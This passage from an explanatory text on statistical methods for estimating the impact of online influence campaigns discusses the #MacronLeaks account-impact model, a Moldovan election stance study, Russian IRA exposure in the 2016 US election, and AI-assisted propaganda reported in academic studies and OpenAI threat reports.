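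This is more hopeful than the proof by Shalizi and Thomas might suggest, because rich data can make the bias small even if they can't guarantee that it is zero. But Eckles and Bakshy had Facebook's internal records and studied behavior that Facebook logs every day. To study a belief the same way, researchers would need a long series of each user's past survey answers, which hardly anybody has.

### Estimating the impact of one account

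The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to a real influence campaign comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. In May 2017, hours before a legally required media blackout ahead of the French presidential run-off, somebody leaked thousands of documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The hashtag #MacronLeaks spread quickly on Twitter. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2018), in *Influence Estimation on Social Media Networks Using Causal Inference*, tried to estimate how much individual accounts had contributed. They proceeded as follows:

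1. They collected more than 20 million tweets from April and May 2017 and selected the ones with the hashtag. They call such a set of related tweets a narrative.
2. They built a network of the 5,370 accounts that took part, with 124,259 interactions between them. If one account often retweets another, the model assumes that the second probably influences the first. The exact strength is unknown, so the model treats it as a random number that depends on how often the two interacted.
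3. They chose one account as the source of the narrative.
4. They calculated every other account's exposure to that source. One-step exposure comes directly from the source, two-step exposure comes through one intermediary, and so on. They took the logarithm of each exposure plus one, so that each repetition adds less than the last.
5. They modelled the number of tweets each account posted in the narrative, using a Poisson distribution, which is a standard choice for counts.
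6. They used the fitted model to predict how much every account would have tweeted with the source and without it.

The model for the expected number of tweets λ from account i is

log λᵢ = τZᵢ + τγ₁sᵢ⁽¹⁾ + τγ₁γ₂sᵢ⁽²⁾ + … + βxᵢ + μ + εᵢ

Zᵢ is 1 if the account is the source, and sᵢ⁽¹⁾ and sᵢ⁽²⁾ are its log-transformed one-step and two-step exposures. The γs make the effect fade with each step. The characteristics xᵢ are the account's popularity and its language, which stands in for its community. The baseline μ is the same for every account, and εᵢ allows for other differences between accounts. The model is in effect an exposure mapping whose weights the researchers estimate from the data.

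Suppose τ is 1, γ₁ is 0.5, and an account has a one-step exposure of 3 and no other exposure. The exposure adds 0.5 × log(4), or 0.69, to the logarithm of λ, which doubles the expected number of tweets. If the account would have posted two tweets without the source, the source's estimated effect on that account is two additional tweets. The source's impact is the average of this effect over all accounts in the network.

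The table shows some of the results. Smith and colleagues anonymised three of the names.

| Account | Tweets with the hashtag | Followers | Estimated impact (extra tweets per account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| @JackPosobiec | 95 | 261,000 | 5.60 |
| @UserB | 260 | 3,000 | 4.84 |
| @wikileaks | 25 | 5.5 million | 4.18 |
| @Pamela_Moore13 | 4 | 54,000 | 4.16 |
| @UserC | 1,305 | under 1,000 | 0.80 |
| @UserA | 256 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

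In this model, the number of posts a user writes appears to be a poor guide to their impact. UserA and UserB tweeted about equally often, and neither had many followers, but UserB's estimated impact was almost a hundred times as large. Smith and colleagues explain that UserB connected the English-speaking part of the network to the French-speaking part. UserC posted more than anyone else in the table but had little impact.

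The sizes of these estimates deserve more suspicion than their ranking. @Pamela_Moore13, a false identity run from Russia, has an estimated impact of 4.16 extra tweets per account, or about 22,000 across 5,370 accounts. It used the hashtag four times and collected about 4,000 retweets. Most of its estimated impact would therefore have to be indirect, and the size of that indirect impact depends on the model's assumptions about how influence spreads. The impacts of different accounts can't be added together, because each calculation treats one account as the only source.

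A later paper on the same approach, *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* by Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), states the method's main assumption: given the recorded characteristics, both the choice of source and the influence network must be unrelated to how much people would have tweeted. Smith and colleagues say that the assumption about the network often fails, for example because people who tweet a lot about everything also become hubs, so they adjust for popularity and community. Judging by the Facebook results, adjusting for so few characteristics probably leaves a good deal of homophily uncorrected. Accounts that disliked Macron would have retweeted one another and also tweeted about the leak without any prompting.

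### Why more posts do not mean more believers

Even if every assumption held, the method would estimate how many tweets an account caused, not how many people's beliefs it changed. A tweet that mocks the leak counts as much as one that endorses it. The 2020 paper applies the method to rumours about Macron's finances. The accounts with the highest impact include the news agencies AP and Reuters, which were reporting on the story.

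The 2020 paper also describes software that detects accounts belonging to influence operations. About 96% of the accounts it flagged did belong to such operations, and it found 79% of the influence-operation accounts in the test data. Several accounts that Twitter and the US Congress had already identified as Russian had high estimated impacts, which Smith and colleagues describe as partial validation.

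That supports their claim to have found the right accounts, but it is almost no evidence that the estimated impacts are the right size. We can know who ran @Pamela_Moore13 without knowing whether it caused 22,000 tweets, 2,000 or none. To check the estimates, somebody would have to silence randomly chosen accounts and measure how many fewer tweets the rest of the network posted.

### The Moldovan election

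Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, asked whether seeing a political position makes people express it. The election pitted the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, against Alexandr Stoianoglo, whose backers included a party with traditional links to Russia. The researchers used a language model to sort about 45,700 posts from X by their stance on Europe and Russia. They had no record of what anyone saw, so they counted a user as exposed to a stance if an account that the user had previously retweeted had already expressed it.

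The study adjusted for unrecorded traits using the wording and emotional tone of posts as clues. The table shows how much exposure is estimated to increase the probability that a post expresses a stance.

| Stance | Estimated increase | Exposed posts | Unexposed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Europe | 22 points | 614 | 703 |
| Anti-Europe | 25 points | 160 | 1,157 |
| Anti-Russia | 25 points | 840 | 477 |
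| Pro-Russia | 52 points | 21 | 1,296 |

These effects are far larger than persuasion research usually finds, and homophily is an obvious alternative explanation. People mostly retweet accounts they agree with, so this kind of exposure partly measures the opinion it is supposed to have caused. The adjustment also uses the text of the post whose stance is the outcome, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

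The stated precision is misleading too. The pro-Russian estimate has a margin of ±0.02 percentage points, but it is based on 21 exposed posts, few enough that chance alone would typically move a proportion near one half by about 11 points. The margins seem to describe how much the estimates varied across ten software runs with different random starting points. Piras and colleagues advise caution about the pro-Russian figure and say that their adjustment can't fully remove bias from unmeasured causes. The outcome again measures people's posts rather than their beliefs.

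### Russian accounts and American voters in 2016

A better-designed study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users about their views in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election in November. It examined a campaign in which the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The researchers collected every post from the accounts the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian. This measures potential exposure, because nobody knows which of those posts the respondents saw.

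About 15 people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts, so a list of the Russian accounts' followers would have missed most of the exposure.

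Eady and colleagues then compared changes in people's views with their exposure. The survey asked for views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and also measured general ideology. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of fixed differences between respondents, such as lifelong loyalty to one party. It doesn't remove differences in how people's views were already changing, and Eady and colleagues say that their estimates can't confidently be called causal.

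They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in views on the issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. Their model predicts that exposure reduced Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

### Reading a result of "no effect"

A study that fails to find an effect is evidence against only the effects its interval excludes. Suppose one study of the congestion-charge posts estimates an effect of 0 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.3. That result counts against the average effect of 0.7 points in the running example. If another study also estimates 0 but has an interval from −3 to 3, its result is compatible with that effect, with one four times as large, and with a backlash.

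For 17 of their 18 outcomes on issues and perceived polarisation, Eady and colleagues could reject a relationship with exposure to Russian posts larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that is 5 points on a 100-point scale. This result counts against the idea that the posts moved exposed users as far as a 200-word message moves people in a survey. It does not rule out a smaller effect, such as the 0.12 standard deviations by which switching on X's algorithm shifted political views.

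Even the top of the interval for the voting result implies a shift smaller than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. If a net 0.78% of Twitter users, the top of the interval, had switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about 1.6 points among Twitter users. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the gap would have moved by roughly 0.3 points overall. This reasoning depends on the adjustment being adequate, and it covers only the effect on people with Russian posts in their own timelines.

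The null result also may not hold for people who weren't exposed. Strong Republicans had little room to move towards Trump, so an effect near zero among them doesn't show how undecided voters would have reacted to the same posts. And if only heavy exposure persuades people, 15 heavily exposed respondents are too few to detect the effect.

Interference could also have hidden an effect if Russian stories reached the other respondents through television or conversation. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which would have damaged trust in the election even among people who never saw a Russian post. Comparing exposed with unexposed users would not detect this damage.

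### Campaigns that used AI

The Russian accounts of 2016 predate modern language models, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a campaign that adopted one partway through. DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using a language model to rewrite them, which became obvious when notes from the model about its instructions appeared in the published text.

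After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period beforehand, on a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. To test persuasion, they had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

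Like other survey experiments, this one doesn't show how many Americans read the articles on the site, or what those readers came to believe. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles gives the site 2.4 times the influence only if each new article gets as many readers as an old one did.

Reports from AI companies give some idea of how many people such campaigns reach. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an operation that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a fake think tank. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which means it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI gave a lower rating, Category One, to a China-linked operation that spread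 false claims about ChatGPT. Most of that operation's posts got little or no visible engagement, and there was no evidence that it had spread beyond a single platform.

These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, which may be less skilful than the ones it missed. Views and followers also don't measure belief. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

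Even reach is hard to attribute to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that published them was probably a main reason for the difference. If popular accounts use AI more or less than obscure ones, comparing views of AI-written and human-written posts will mostly measure the popularity of the accounts.
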